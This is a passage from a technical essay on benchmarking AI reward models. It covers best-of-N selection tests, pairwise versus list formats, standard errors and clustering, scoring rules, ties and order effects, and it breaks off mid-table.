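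On the same answers, Athene-RM-70B has a maximum score of 63.3%, an end score of 60.5% and an error of 0.131. Its maximum is higher than InternLM2's, but the choice between them matters far more to a developer who plans to draw 32 answers, because InternLM2's score drops so much by then.

These numbers also depend on which model wrote the answers. With answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, InternLM2's score falls only from a maximum of 60.8% to 58.1% at the end. A developer who had tested only on Llama's answers would have had little warning of the larger drop on Haiku's.

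Frick's team chose K = 32 partly because picking the best of 32 responses shifts a language model's output from its usual answers about as far as reinforcement learning does. That similarity does not establish whether the curve also predicts the results of training.

### AceMath's selection test

*AceMath* includes a simpler selection test, AceMath-RewardBench. Eight language models each wrote eight solutions to every problem in seven mathematics and science datasets, which gives 64 solutions per problem. The test draws eight of the 64 at random, the reward model picks one, and the test checks whether its answer is correct. It repeats this with 100 random seeds and averages the results.

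| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 77.2% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.2% |
| Majority vote | 65.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 62.8% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.5% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.3% |

The perfect selector picks a correct solution whenever a draw contains one. It scores 77.2%, so on average about 23% of the draws contained no correct solution.

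Majority voting picks the most common final answer among the solutions and uses no reward model. It beat both InternLM2 models, which had scored about 95% on the mathematics pairs in the original RewardBench. A developer who trusted the pairs would have run a reward model and got worse results than by counting answers. I don't see how a fixed item with one correct answer could reveal this problem. In the triangle example, three of the four responses answer "obtuse", so a majority vote fails by design.

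The two reference points also allow a result to be expressed as a share of the possible gain. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* does this for 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The paper's reward model raised accuracy 9.8 points above that of a single answer, and a perfect selector would have raised it 14.6 points, so the reward model achieved 67% of the possible gain. The best competing method achieved 41%. These shares are easier to compare across language models than raw accuracy, which depends heavily on how good the sampled answers are.

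AceMath's test barely separates reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Every model scored between 95.1% and 97.2% because nearly all the solutions were correct. Each draw also mixes solutions from eight language models to keep any one model's style from dominating, but a deployed reward model usually chooses among answers from a single model.

The team tried that too, using solutions from AceMath-7B-Instruct alone. When AceMath-72B-RM chose among them, average accuracy rose from 72.6% with 8 solutions to 74.4% with 128. This time, accuracy didn't fall as the number of solutions grew, but using 16 times as many raised it by less than 2 points.

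AceMath-72B-RM's first place also calls for some caution. Its developers built the benchmark, and at least four of the eight language models in the test also wrote solutions for the reward model's training data.

### What each side concedes

RM-Bench makes nine comparisons per prompt, which suggests that one pair isn't enough to evaluate a reward model. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't show how often a reward model will pick a correct answer from 32 candidates, or whether it will beat a majority vote.

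Filtering the prompts makes sampled sets somewhat less realistic. Frick's team dropped every prompt on which all 32 answers were correct or all were wrong. They also dropped most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, partly to exclude lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. The typical remaining prompt has between 4 and 28 correct answers. This filtering is sensible, but it removes many of the very easy and very hard prompts that a deployed reward model will be used on.

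Sampled sets also need an easy way to label answers, so PPE uses pairs of answers and human votes for open-ended conversation. It also uses pairs for generative judges, because a language model can't easily compare 32 answers at once. For each prompt, PPE draws five pairs from the sampled answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Pairs and sampling are therefore compatible, since how many answers to compare is a separate choice from where they come from.

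Developers can also use both formats. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes an evaluation suite that combines RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which use pairs, with RewardBench 2 and PPE.

Five points remain in dispute:

- Lower chance scores might make comparisons between reward models more precise, or the same checking effort might do more good if it went into extra prompts.
- An all-or-nothing rule penalizes a single overrated answer, as best-of-N sampling does, but it discards the separate comparisons that made RM-Bench's results informative.
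- A third or ninth wrong answer may expose a new weakness or just repeat a mistake that the first one already contained.
- Forced errors let a tester target a particular weakness, while sampled errors show how often it comes up in a given language model's answers.
- It is unclear which format, if any, best predicts how well a reward model will train a language model or select its answers.

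## Whether a lower chance score gives tighter error bars

Malik and colleagues chose four responses per item partly because a 25% baseline should make scores near chance more robust. The usual formula for sampling error supports this only for reward models that do little better than guessing. For good reward models, extra wrong responses widen the error bar. They can still make two good models easier to tell apart, because the gap between the scores grows faster than the sampling error.

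### The error bar on one score

If the builders of a benchmark had collected a different 160 prompts of the same kind, the same reward model would have scored slightly higher or lower. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, recommends printing it beside every score. When each item counts as either 1 or 0, the formula is

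$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of items passed and $n$ is the number of items. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is the 95% confidence interval.

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. A random scorer passes 50% of pairs, so its score is noisiest on pairs. On 160 items, the size of RewardBench 2's precise instruction-following domain, the random scorer's standard error is 3.95 points with pairs, 3.42 with four responses and 2.37 with ten. A lower chance score therefore tightens the error bar for a random scorer, by about 13% with four responses.

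But developers rarely want to measure a random scorer. A good reward model gets most pairs right, and adding more wrong answers to each item lowers its score towards 50%, where the error bar is widest.

### A simple model of how far scores fall

Suppose a reward model has odds of $o$ to 1 of scoring the chosen response above any one distractor. If it is right on 90% of pairs, the odds are 9 to 1. The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to more than two responses. The chosen response gets a weight of $o$, each distractor gets a weight of 1, and a response's probability of scoring highest is its share of the total weight. The probability that the chosen response beats all $k-1$ distractors is therefore

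$$P = \frac{o}{o + k - 1}$$

With $o = 1$ this gives $1/k$, the chance baseline. With $o = 9$ and four responses it gives 9/12, or 75%.

This choice model is only an illustration. It assumes that all distractors are equally tempting and that every prompt is equally hard. If the distractors share a mistake, as in the triangle example, the score will fall less.

| Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy with four responses | Standard error, 160 pairs | Standard error, 160 four-response items |
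|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3.95 points | 3.42 points |
| 63% | 37% | 3.81 points | 3.81 points |
| 75% | 50% | 3.42 points | 3.95 points |
| 90% | 75% | 2.37 points | 3.42 points |
| 98% | 94% | 1.11 points | 1.84 points |

For the reward model that is right on 90% of pairs, moving from pairs to four responses raises the standard error from $0.30/\sqrt{n}$ to $0.43/\sqrt{n}$. Four responses give a narrower error bar than pairs only when pairwise accuracy is below about 63%.

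Even close to chance, the benefit of a lower chance score is small. The lowest precise instruction-following score in RewardBench 2's table of top models was 35.0%. That is 10 points above chance, or 2.9 times a random scorer's standard error. Under the choice model, the same reward model would get about 62% on pairs, which is 12 points above chance, or 3.0 times a random scorer's standard error. So using four responses would make it no easier to show that this reward model does better than guessing.

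### Telling two reward models apart

A wider error bar matters less if the scores are also further apart. For two reward models that pass 90% and 92% of pairs, the choice model predicts scores of 75.0% and 79.3% with four responses. The gap more than doubles, from 2.0 points to 4.3, while its standard error grows by a factor of only about 1.5.

Near chance, the opposite happens. Accuracies of 50% and 55% on pairs become 25.0% and 28.9%, so the gap shrinks from 5.0 points to 3.9. The noise also shrinks, but by less.

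A sample-size calculation puts both effects on one scale. The table shows how many items a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if each reward model is tested on a separate set of items.

| Accuracies on pairs | Accuracies with four responses | Pairs needed | Four-response items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 25.0% and 28.9% | about 1,560 | about 1,980 |
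| 70% and 75% | 43.8% and 50.0% | about 1,250 | about 1,000 |
| 90% and 92% | 75.0% and 79.3% | about 3,210 | about 1,490 |

In the choice model, a small difference in ability produces a gap in scores proportional to $p(1-p)$, while the noise is proportional to the square root of $p(1-p)$. A test therefore separates similar reward models best when their scores are near 50%, which is also where each score has its widest error bar. A format chosen for its narrow error bars would often separate good reward models less well.

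The gain looks smaller if most of the work is checking responses. For the 90% and 92% models, 1,490 four-response items contain about 5,960 responses, only 7% fewer than the 6,420 or so in 3,210 pairs. For the 70% and 75% models, four-response items need more responses than pairs do, about 4,000 compared with 2,500. Adding distractors to each item makes sense when good prompts are scarce or when the reward models already pass nearly all the pairs. Otherwise, the same checking effort may be more useful on new prompts.

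The choice model gives a weak reward model a slight edge on every item, which could be too pessimistic. In the guessing model from the case for several wrong answers, a weak reward model is instead fully reliable on a few items and guesses on the rest, so 50% and 55% on pairs become 25.0% and 32.5% on four-response items. About 570 four-response items would then be enough, compared with 1,560 pairs. A builder could find out which model is closer to the truth by scoring each distractor in a set of four-response items separately as well as together.

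### What RMB's two formats show

RMB allows a direct comparison of pairs and lists because Zhou and colleagues made both from the same pool of prompts and responses. Scores were an average of 17.5 percentage points lower on lists than on pairs. Some of the reward models in their table score each response, and others are generative judges that compare the winner with one loser at a time.

| Reward model | Type | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists |
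|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | Scores | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | Scores | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Judge | 67.5% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scores | 65.3% | 47.2% | 72.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Judge | 61.3% | 28.9% | 60.2% | 24.9% |
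| Tulu-v2.5-13b-preference-mix-rm | Scores | 56.2% | 35.5% | 54.5% | 35.1% |

The reward models' scores also varied more on lists than on pairs. On helpfulness, the standard deviation (how far scores typically lie from the average) was 12.1 points on lists and 7.6 on pairs. On harmlessness, it was 13.2 on lists and 6.9 on pairs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that lists distinguish better between reward models.

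How easily a benchmark can tell reward models apart depends on the spread of their scores relative to the noise, so a larger spread alone isn't enough. If a benchmark reported every score on a scale twice as long, the spread would double, but so would every error bar, and no two models would be easier to tell apart.

Some of the spread also comes from how the judges work. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beats Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B by 2 points on the helpfulness pairs but trails it by almost 11 on the lists. The order of Llama 2 70B Chat and the Tulu model also reverses between pairs and lists. Across the whole table, judges lost on average 19.1 points on helpfulness and 22.2 on harmlessness from pairs to lists, while models that output scores lost 16.7 and 15.8.

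One likely reason is that the two types have different chance baselines. A model that gives each response a random score passes a four-response list 25% of the time, but a judge that guesses each comparison independently passes only 12.5%. A weak or inconsistent judge therefore loses more on lists than an equally accurate scoring model.

Leaving the judges out removes most of the extra spread. For the eight reward models that output scores, the published figures give a standard deviation of 10.7 points on the helpfulness lists and 8.7 on the pairs. For harmlessness, they give 9.4 on the lists and 7.5 on the pairs. The standard deviation is still about a quarter larger on the lists, compared with 60 to 90% larger when the judges are included.

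The two formats also rank the models in nearly the same order on helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

### Several pairs from one prompt

RMB's pairs aren't independent, which complicates comparing the noise in its two formats. Zhou and colleagues made 10,067 pairs from 2,134 helpfulness prompts, or nearly five per prompt. A reward model that misinterprets a prompt may get every pair for that prompt wrong. The simple formula treats those pairs as independent, so its error bar is too narrow.

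Miller recommends clustered standard errors when test items come in groups. The calculation adds a term for each pair of items in the same group, and this term is positive when a model tends to pass or fail both. In results from Anthropic's models, the adjustment raised the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, it tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

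For groups of equal size, a simpler formula gives the factor by which the variance (the square of the standard error) increases:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. If $\rho$ is 0, the items give as much information as independent ones. If it is 1, a group of nine items gives no more information than a single item.

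RM-Bench, for example, makes nine comparisons per prompt, so its 183 chat prompts give 1,647 comparisons. For a reward model with 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points if all the comparisons are independent, and 3.4 if the model always gets all nine comparisons for a prompt right or all nine wrong. The nine results can't always match for a model like BTRM, which does far better on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones, but they are unlikely to be independent because all nine comparisons contain the same factual question and the same mistake.

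The correction can be large enough to make a ranking unreliable. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has many questions for each underlying rule. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the simple formula gives a 95% confidence interval of ±1.2 points. Correcting for the grouping widens it to ±7.5 points, and the benchmark can't separate the three leading models, which score within a point of each other.

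A best-of-k item avoids much of this problem because it combines all the comparisons for a prompt into one pass or fail result. With one such item per prompt, the simple formula gives a reasonable error bar. However, the item discards information about the separate comparisons that a pairwise average would keep.

On RMB's helpfulness items, the reward models average about 57% accuracy on lists and 75% on pairs. The simple formula gives standard errors of 1.08 points for the 2,109 lists and 0.43 points for the pairs. The spread in accuracy across models is then about 11 times the standard error on lists and 18 times on pairs, so pairs separate the models better. But if each model got all the pairs from a prompt right or all of them wrong, the standard error on pairs would be 0.94 points and the ratio would fall to 8.

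RMB's pairs separate the reward models better than its lists do, despite the smaller spread, if the correlation between results on pairs from the same prompt is below about 0.4. For the eight models that output scores, the threshold is about 0.8. The standard deviations alone therefore can't settle the question. These estimates slightly favour the lists, since some lists also share a prompt. They also compare the two sets as published, in which the pairs greatly outnumber the lists, so they don't show which format is better item for item.

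### Comparing two reward models on the same items

The sample sizes above assume that each reward model gets its own items. In practice, all the models on a leaderboard take the same test, and a paired comparison uses this fact. It looks at the difference between two models on each item, so the items that both pass or both fail drop out. The variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

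The covariance, $\text{Cov}(A,B)$, is positive when the two models tend to pass the same items. The larger it is, the less noise there is in the difference between their scores.

Suppose two reward models are tested on the same 160 items (invented numbers). Both pass 90 and both fail 46. Model A alone passes 18, and model B alone passes 6. A's score is 67.5% and B's is 60.0%, a gap of 7.5 points. If a tester sees only the two scores, the standard error of the gap is 5.4 points, and a gap this large could easily be luck. If the tester also sees each model's result on every item, the standard error is 3.0 points. The gap is then 2.5 standard errors, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96.

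Wang (2025) measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of language models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On many tests, the standard error of the paired difference was close to that of a single model's score. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times as large. On a test with 164 questions and scores near 50%, pairing reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8.

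All of Wang's data come from tests of whether language models answer correctly, so the rule may not carry over to reward models. For example, a language model can answer the same question differently each time, while a reward model that outputs a score normally gives the same response the same score, so only the choice of items adds noise. Generative judges do vary between runs, so a tester can also reduce their noise by averaging several verdicts per item.

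Pairing models' results by item works equally well whether each item has two responses or ten. A leaderboard only has to publish each model's result on every item for anyone to do the calculation. If the goal is to make comparisons on an existing benchmark more precise, this takes much less work than writing new distractors.

### The error in a RewardBench 2 average

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, but its final score is less precise than that number suggests. The score is the unweighted mean of six domain scores, so the noise in a domain with 102 prompts counts as much as the noise in one with 495. If the domains are independent, the standard error of the mean is

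$$\text{SE}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 + \dots + \text{SE}_6^2}$$

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the paper's table with 84.1%, the domain figures are:

| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error | Share of the variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | 1.7 points | 6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3% | 3.7 points | 33% |
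| Math | 183 | 77.6% | 3.1 points | 23% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | 0.8 points | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4% | 0.6 points | 1% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2% | 3.9 points | 35% |

The standard error of the mean is about 1.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82.0% to 86.2%. This calculation treats each Ties prompt as a pass or fail, although the real Ties score also depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are. Miller notes that the pass-or-fail formula tends to overstate the error when items can earn partial credit, so the true standard error may be slightly lower.

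Three small domains contain 24% of the prompts but account for about 91% of the variance. Adding 500 Safety prompts would barely improve the final score's precision, while adding 100 precise instruction following prompts would help noticeably. Weighting every prompt equally would cut the standard error to about 0.7 points, but the nearly saturated Safety and Focus domains would then make up half the score.

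The runner-up, a version of LMUnit, scored 82.1%, 2.0 points behind the leader. Without pairing, the standard error of that gap is about 1.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If Wang's rule holds for reward models, pairing would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points, and the gap would still be just short of significance. The other version of LMUnit scored 80.5%, 3.6 points behind the leader, so the leader is probably better than that version on this kind of item.

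Scores for individual domains are much less precise. Even with Wang's rule, a true difference on the 160 precise instruction-following items would have to be about 10 points for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference half that size with the same probability would take four times as many prompts.

Wang also argues that hard questions can't yet make up for small samples. A single success is strong evidence when passing by luck is very unlikely, but most attempts will fail and reveal little. Lowering the chance score has the same limitation, because an item that nearly every reward model fails does little to distinguish between them.

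### Comparing a whole leaderboard

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that testing every pair of models on a leaderboard creates a multiple-comparisons problem. The 21 reward models in RewardBench 2's table form 210 pairs. If all 21 were equally good, about 10 pairs would still show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this with a stricter threshold across all the comparisons. It can also resample whole groups of related items and estimate how many items a test needs.

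*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that many neighbouring models on two language-model leaderboards were too close for the benchmarks to separate once the analysis allowed for such problems. Published error bars are also often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

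## How the scoring rule changes the result

So far, a reward model has either passed or failed a best-of-k item. But each item produces k scores, and a tester can turn them into a result in several ways. The choice can reverse the ranking of two reward models, and it can halve the score a generative judge gets by guessing.

### Four rules for the same scores

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2.1 and the three distractors 2.3, 0.4 and −1.0 (invented numbers). The chosen response scores slightly below one distractor and above the other two.

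| Rule | What it measures | Result for this item | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing accuracy | Whether the chosen response outscores every distractor | 0 | 25% |
| Pairwise average | The share of distractors that the chosen response outscores | 2/3 | 50% |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the chosen response's rank | 1/2 | about 52% |
| Softmax probability | The chosen response's share of the exponentiated scores | about 0.41 | 25% |

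The softmax probability extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two responses:

$$\frac{e^{r(x,c)}}{e^{r(x,c)} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} e^{r(x,d_j)}}$$

Here that is 8.17 / (8.17 + 9.97 + 1.49 + 0.37), or about 0.41.

Random scores put the chosen response in each of the four ranks equally often, so the baseline for reciprocal rank is (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) / 4, or about 0.52. The softmax baseline is 25% because the four shares always add up to 1 and have the same average when scores are random.

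Only the softmax probability depends on how far apart the scores are, so it can distinguish a narrow loss from a large one. It also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Multiplying all four scores by 10 leaves their order unchanged but lowers the probability from 0.41 to 0.12. Malik and colleagues point out that reward models can have widely different score ranges, and in one analysis they convert scores to ranks before comparing models.

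The softmax probability is more useful in training. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for answers about images and videos by minimizing the negative logarithm of this probability, which would be about 0.90 for the item above. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry penalty. For testing, they report all-or-nothing accuracy on sets of four responses.

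The other three rules can rank two reward models differently. Suppose that on 100 four-response items, model A ranks the chosen response first 60 times and last 40 times, while model B ranks it first 50 times and second 50 times.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Pairwise average | 60% | 83% |
| Reciprocal rank | 70% | 75% |

A developer who needs only the top answer from sets like these should use model A, even though model B scores higher under two of the three rules.

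### Verdicts that don't form an order

RMB's rule for lists is all-or-nothing accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues calculate by multiplying the results of separate comparisons. For $n$ lists, the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \prod_{d \in D_i} g(c_i, d)$$

Here $c_i$ is the winner of list $i$, and $D_i$ is the set of its losers. The function $g$ is 1 if the reward model prefers the winner to a given loser and 0 otherwise. The preference comes from comparing the two responses' scores or, for a generative judge, from a direct verdict on the pair. Replacing the product with an average over the losers gives the pairwise average.

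The formula is the same for scores and verdicts, but the chance baseline is different. Random scores pass 25% of four-response lists, while a judge that flips a coin for each comparison passes only 12.5%. This is because scores always put the four responses in a single order, so one of them has to come first. Separate verdicts don't have to form an order, since a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Four responses make six pairs, so the coin flips have 64 possible outcomes, and any particular response beats the other three in 8 of them. Some response therefore beats all the others in half of the outcomes, and the other half have no overall winner.

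The two baselines move further apart as lists get longer. With nine distractors, random scores pass 10% of items and coin flips pass about 0.2%. Readers therefore need to know how a judge produced its verdicts before deciding whether its score is close to chance. If every list in RMB's harmlessness set had three distractors, Llama 2 70B Chat's 24.9% would be close to chance for a model that outputs scores, but about twice what a coin-flipping judge would get.

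*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* lists even lower scores for two judges on RewardBench 2's 160 precise instruction-following items, 9.4% for JudgeLRM-7B and 10.0% for RRM-7B. Both scores are more than four standard errors below 25%, but only about one standard error below 12.5%. They could result from comparing the correct answer with each distractor separately, from counting ties or unusable verdicts as failures, or from the judges preferring the distractors.

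RMB's procedure for judges also relies on knowing which response is the winner, which nobody knows in practice. The tester compares that response with each loser in turn, but a judge choosing among unlabelled answers has to run some kind of tournament. In a four-answer knockout, the correct answer has to win only two comparisons. If a judge gets each comparison right 80% of the time, independently, the correct answer wins the knockout 64% of the time but beats all three distractors, as RMB requires, only 51% of the time. A knockout also restores the 25% chance baseline, because it always produces a winner. RMB's rule is therefore harsher on judges than a knockout would be.

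### Picking one of four or rating each

Malik and colleagues avoid separate comparisons on RewardBench 2. They try two protocols for each generative judge:

- **Ranking:** the judge sees the prompt and all four responses together and picks the best.
- **Rating:** the judge sees one response at a time and rates it from 1 to 10, and the tester treats the ratings as scores.

Ranking is the default, according to the code instructions from Ai2, the research institute behind the benchmark. Ranking takes one call to the judge per item, while rating takes four.

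Ratings often tie. If the chosen response is among those with the highest rating, the judge gets one point divided by the number of responses that share that rating. It gets 0.5 points for a tie with one distractor, 0.33 for a tie with two, and 0.25 if all four ratings are equal. This keeps the chance baseline at 25% however coarse the ratings are.

Suppose a judge gives the chosen response 8 and the distractors 8, 8 and 3. Three responses tie for the top score, so the judge earns a third of a point, or 0.33. Breaking the tie at random would give the same score on average but add noise.

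Malik and colleagues found that judges tend to give several responses in an item the same rating. Even so, partial credit has little effect on the results as a whole. Stanford's AIMS lab has published item-level results for 188 models on Malik and colleagues' benchmark, and only about 2% of the entries are fractions. The share is presumably higher among judges that rate each response, because models that output scores rarely produce ties and judges that pick one of four responses can't.

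For each judge, Malik and colleagues report whichever protocol scored higher. They explain that nobody has settled on the best way to prompt judges, and that they wanted to give language models the best chance. This is reasonable for showing what a judge can do, but it slightly favours judges over models that output scores, which have only one result to report.

Reporting the higher of the two protocols' scores biases the result upward, because random error would make one score higher even if the protocols were equally good. If both scores had a standard error of 1.1 points, roughly that of the benchmark leader's overall score, and their errors were independent, the average bias would be about 0.6 points. The real bias is probably smaller because both protocols use the same items. A tester could remove the bias by choosing the protocol on half of the items and reporting its score on the other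 half.

A larger problem is that two judges in the same table may have done different tasks. One may have picked an answer from a list, which requires comparing answers directly, while the other rated each answer in a separate call, which requires applying a consistent standard. A developer who plans to rate answers separately needs the rating score, even if the ranking score is higher.

### Counting ties as errors

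*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* scores preference pairs more strictly, counting a tie as an error. The paper's reward model, ReVeR, writes a list of criteria for each prompt and judges each response separately against it. Some criteria are hard rules, such as a word limit, which a response either meets or doesn't. Others are principles, such as vivid language, scored from 0 to 100.

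Strict counting, which treats ties as errors, makes the chance baseline depend on the rating scale. A judge that picks whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would pass 25% of four-response items with split credit but 20% with strict counting. If it used only 7, 8 and 9, it would still pass 25% with split credit but only 11% with strict counting. A judge can therefore raise its score under strict counting just by spreading out its ratings.

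ReVeR's results show how much the scoring rule can matter. The two responses tied on the hard rules in 41 to 42% of pairs, and the principles then favoured the better response in 58 to 59% of those ties. If ties count as errors, breaking them with the principles adds about 24 percentage points to accuracy. If a tie earns half a point, the principles add only 3 or 4 points, because guessing would get half the tied pairs right.

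A strict scoring rule can also change the reward model itself if developers use the rule in training. One version of ReVeR learned to write criteria through reinforcement learning, with a reward of zero whenever the two responses tied. This penalty pushed the model towards criteria that separate responses. It wrote fewer hard rules and more principles than the version without this training, and on one benchmark's chat prompts the share of ties fell from 3.5% to 0.9%. Accuracy on the same prompts hardly changed, from 52.7% to 52.3%, but the criteria matched those written by experts less well. F1, which combines the share of expert criteria the model finds and the share of its own criteria that match an expert's, fell from 32.1 to 27.0.

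Averaging repeated ratings reduces ties because five whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 have 46 possible averages, while a single rating has only 10 possible values. When ReVeR judged each response five times, average accuracy across eleven test sets rose from 68.1% to 73.5% for one version and from 69.1% to 73.8% for the other. Some of that gain comes from less random error in the ratings rather than fewer ties.

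Judges also sometimes fail to return a usable verdict. ReVeR's developers count a missing verdict as an error on preference benchmarks, but skip that response when choosing the best of several. Malik and colleagues note that some judges' safety filters may have blocked requests in the Safety domain. A judge can therefore score low on Safety because it didn't answer, rather than because it preferred a harmful response.

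### Order effects

Language models used as judges can favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. How much this affects a score depends on how the tester arranges the responses. Consider a judge that always prefers the first response it sees:

| Test | Arrangement | Items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of four | Random order | 25% |
| Three separate comparisons | New random order for each comparison | 12.5% |
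| Three separate comparisons | One random order for the whole item | 50% |
| Three separate comparisons | Chosen response always first | 100% |

In the third row, the chosen response comes first in either all three comparisons or none of them, so the judge's position bias determines the result for the whole item. A benchmark that compares responses separately should therefore randomize the order separately for each comparison or run each one in both orders.

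A judge can prefer the same response in both orders and still be wrong. In one case from *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the prompt required at least 15 uses of the letter p. Response A had 16 and response B had 13. A pairwise judge called Rubric-ARM preferred B in both orders. With A first, its written reason was that only B met the requirement. With B first, its reason was that both failed but B came closer.

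Rating each response separately removes order effects but prevents direct comparison. Yang and colleagues tried to keep the comparison by giving a reward model all the responses in one sequence and having it score each one. The model processes text from left to right, so each response's score can depend on the responses before it. They shuffled the order of the responses during training to discourage position bias.

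They also trained matching reward models that score one response at a time. Their tests with four responses per item have 240 image items and 495 video items. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the base model, joint scoring passed 58.8% of the image items and 47.5% of the video items, compared with 49.6% and 40.6% for separate scoring. But separate scoring did better on three of the four pairwise benchmarks, so the better design for this base model depended on whether the test used pairs or sets of four.

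### The Ties domain

All the rules so far assume that an item has one chosen response. RewardBench 2's Ties prompts have several correct answers, such as the colors of the rainbow, so they need a different rule. Ai2 describes the score as a weighted combination of two conditions:

- **Accuracy:** every correct answer scores higher than every wrong answer.
- **Margin:** the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

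The margin condition tests whether a reward model cares more about correctness than about arbitrary preferences, such as liking red more than violet. The paper describes the combination in words and doesn't state the weights. On a simple reading, the score for one prompt is

$$wA + (1-w)M$$

where $A$ and $M$ are 1 if the accuracy and margin conditions hold and 0 if they don't, and $w$ is the weight on accuracy.

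Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers red at 3.0, green at 2.6 and violet at 2.2, a range of 0.8 points. The table shows what happens as the score of brown, the highest-scoring wrong answer, increases. The gap between correct and wrong answers is the distance from violet, the lowest-scoring correct answer, to brown.

| Brown's score | Gap from violet to brown | Accuracy | Margin | Result |
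|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | Met | Met | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.3 | Met | Not met | $w$ |
| 2.4 | −0.2 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

On this reading, a reward model that meets the margin condition also meets the accuracy condition. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change the result, because both gaps grow by the same factor, so the rule avoids the softmax probability's problem with scale.

Random scores would rarely meet the accuracy condition. With seven correct and seven wrong answers, they would put all the correct ones on top once in 3,432 tries. If guessing scores almost nothing on Ties and 25% on the other five domains, the chance baseline for RewardBench 2's overall score is about 21%, not 25%. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some bad reward models on reversed preferences. One scored 21.9%, close to chance, and another scored 6.1%, so it usually ranked wrong answers above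 correct ones.

Ai2's code requires judges to use ratings for Ties because some prompts have more than 20 answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, some of those answers are certain to get equal ratings, which can help a judge meet both conditions. For example, a judge that rates every correct answer 9 and every wrong answer 8 meets them because its ratings for the correct answers don't differ.

Ties has only 102 prompts, but it can determine which reward model has the higher overall score. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and another from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same combined data. The Qwen-based model scores higher overall, 73.3% to 72.8%, because it scores 87.6% on Ties and the Llama-based model scores 76.4%. Without Ties, the Llama-based model would lead 72.1% to 70.4%.

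### What all-or-nothing scoring discards

All-or-nothing accuracy treats a chosen response that comes second the same as one that comes last. The choice model from the discussion of error bars gives a rough idea of how much information this loses. The choice model describes a reward model by its odds of scoring the chosen response above a given distractor. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds.

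An item's information about the log-odds is the squared rate at which its expected result changes with the log-odds, divided by the variance of the result. If each item gives twice as much information, a tester needs half as many items for the same precision.

At 90% pairwise accuracy, the reward model passes 75% of four-response items. The information from the all-or-nothing result is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. For the pairwise average, the expected number of distractors beaten changes at a rate of 3 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.27. The variance of the number beaten is about 0.32, more than 0.27 because the three comparisons share the chosen response's score. The information from the pairwise average is therefore 0.27² / 0.32, or about 0.23.

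| Pairwise accuracy | One pair | Four responses, all-or-nothing | Four responses, pairwise average | Extra items needed for all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 140% |
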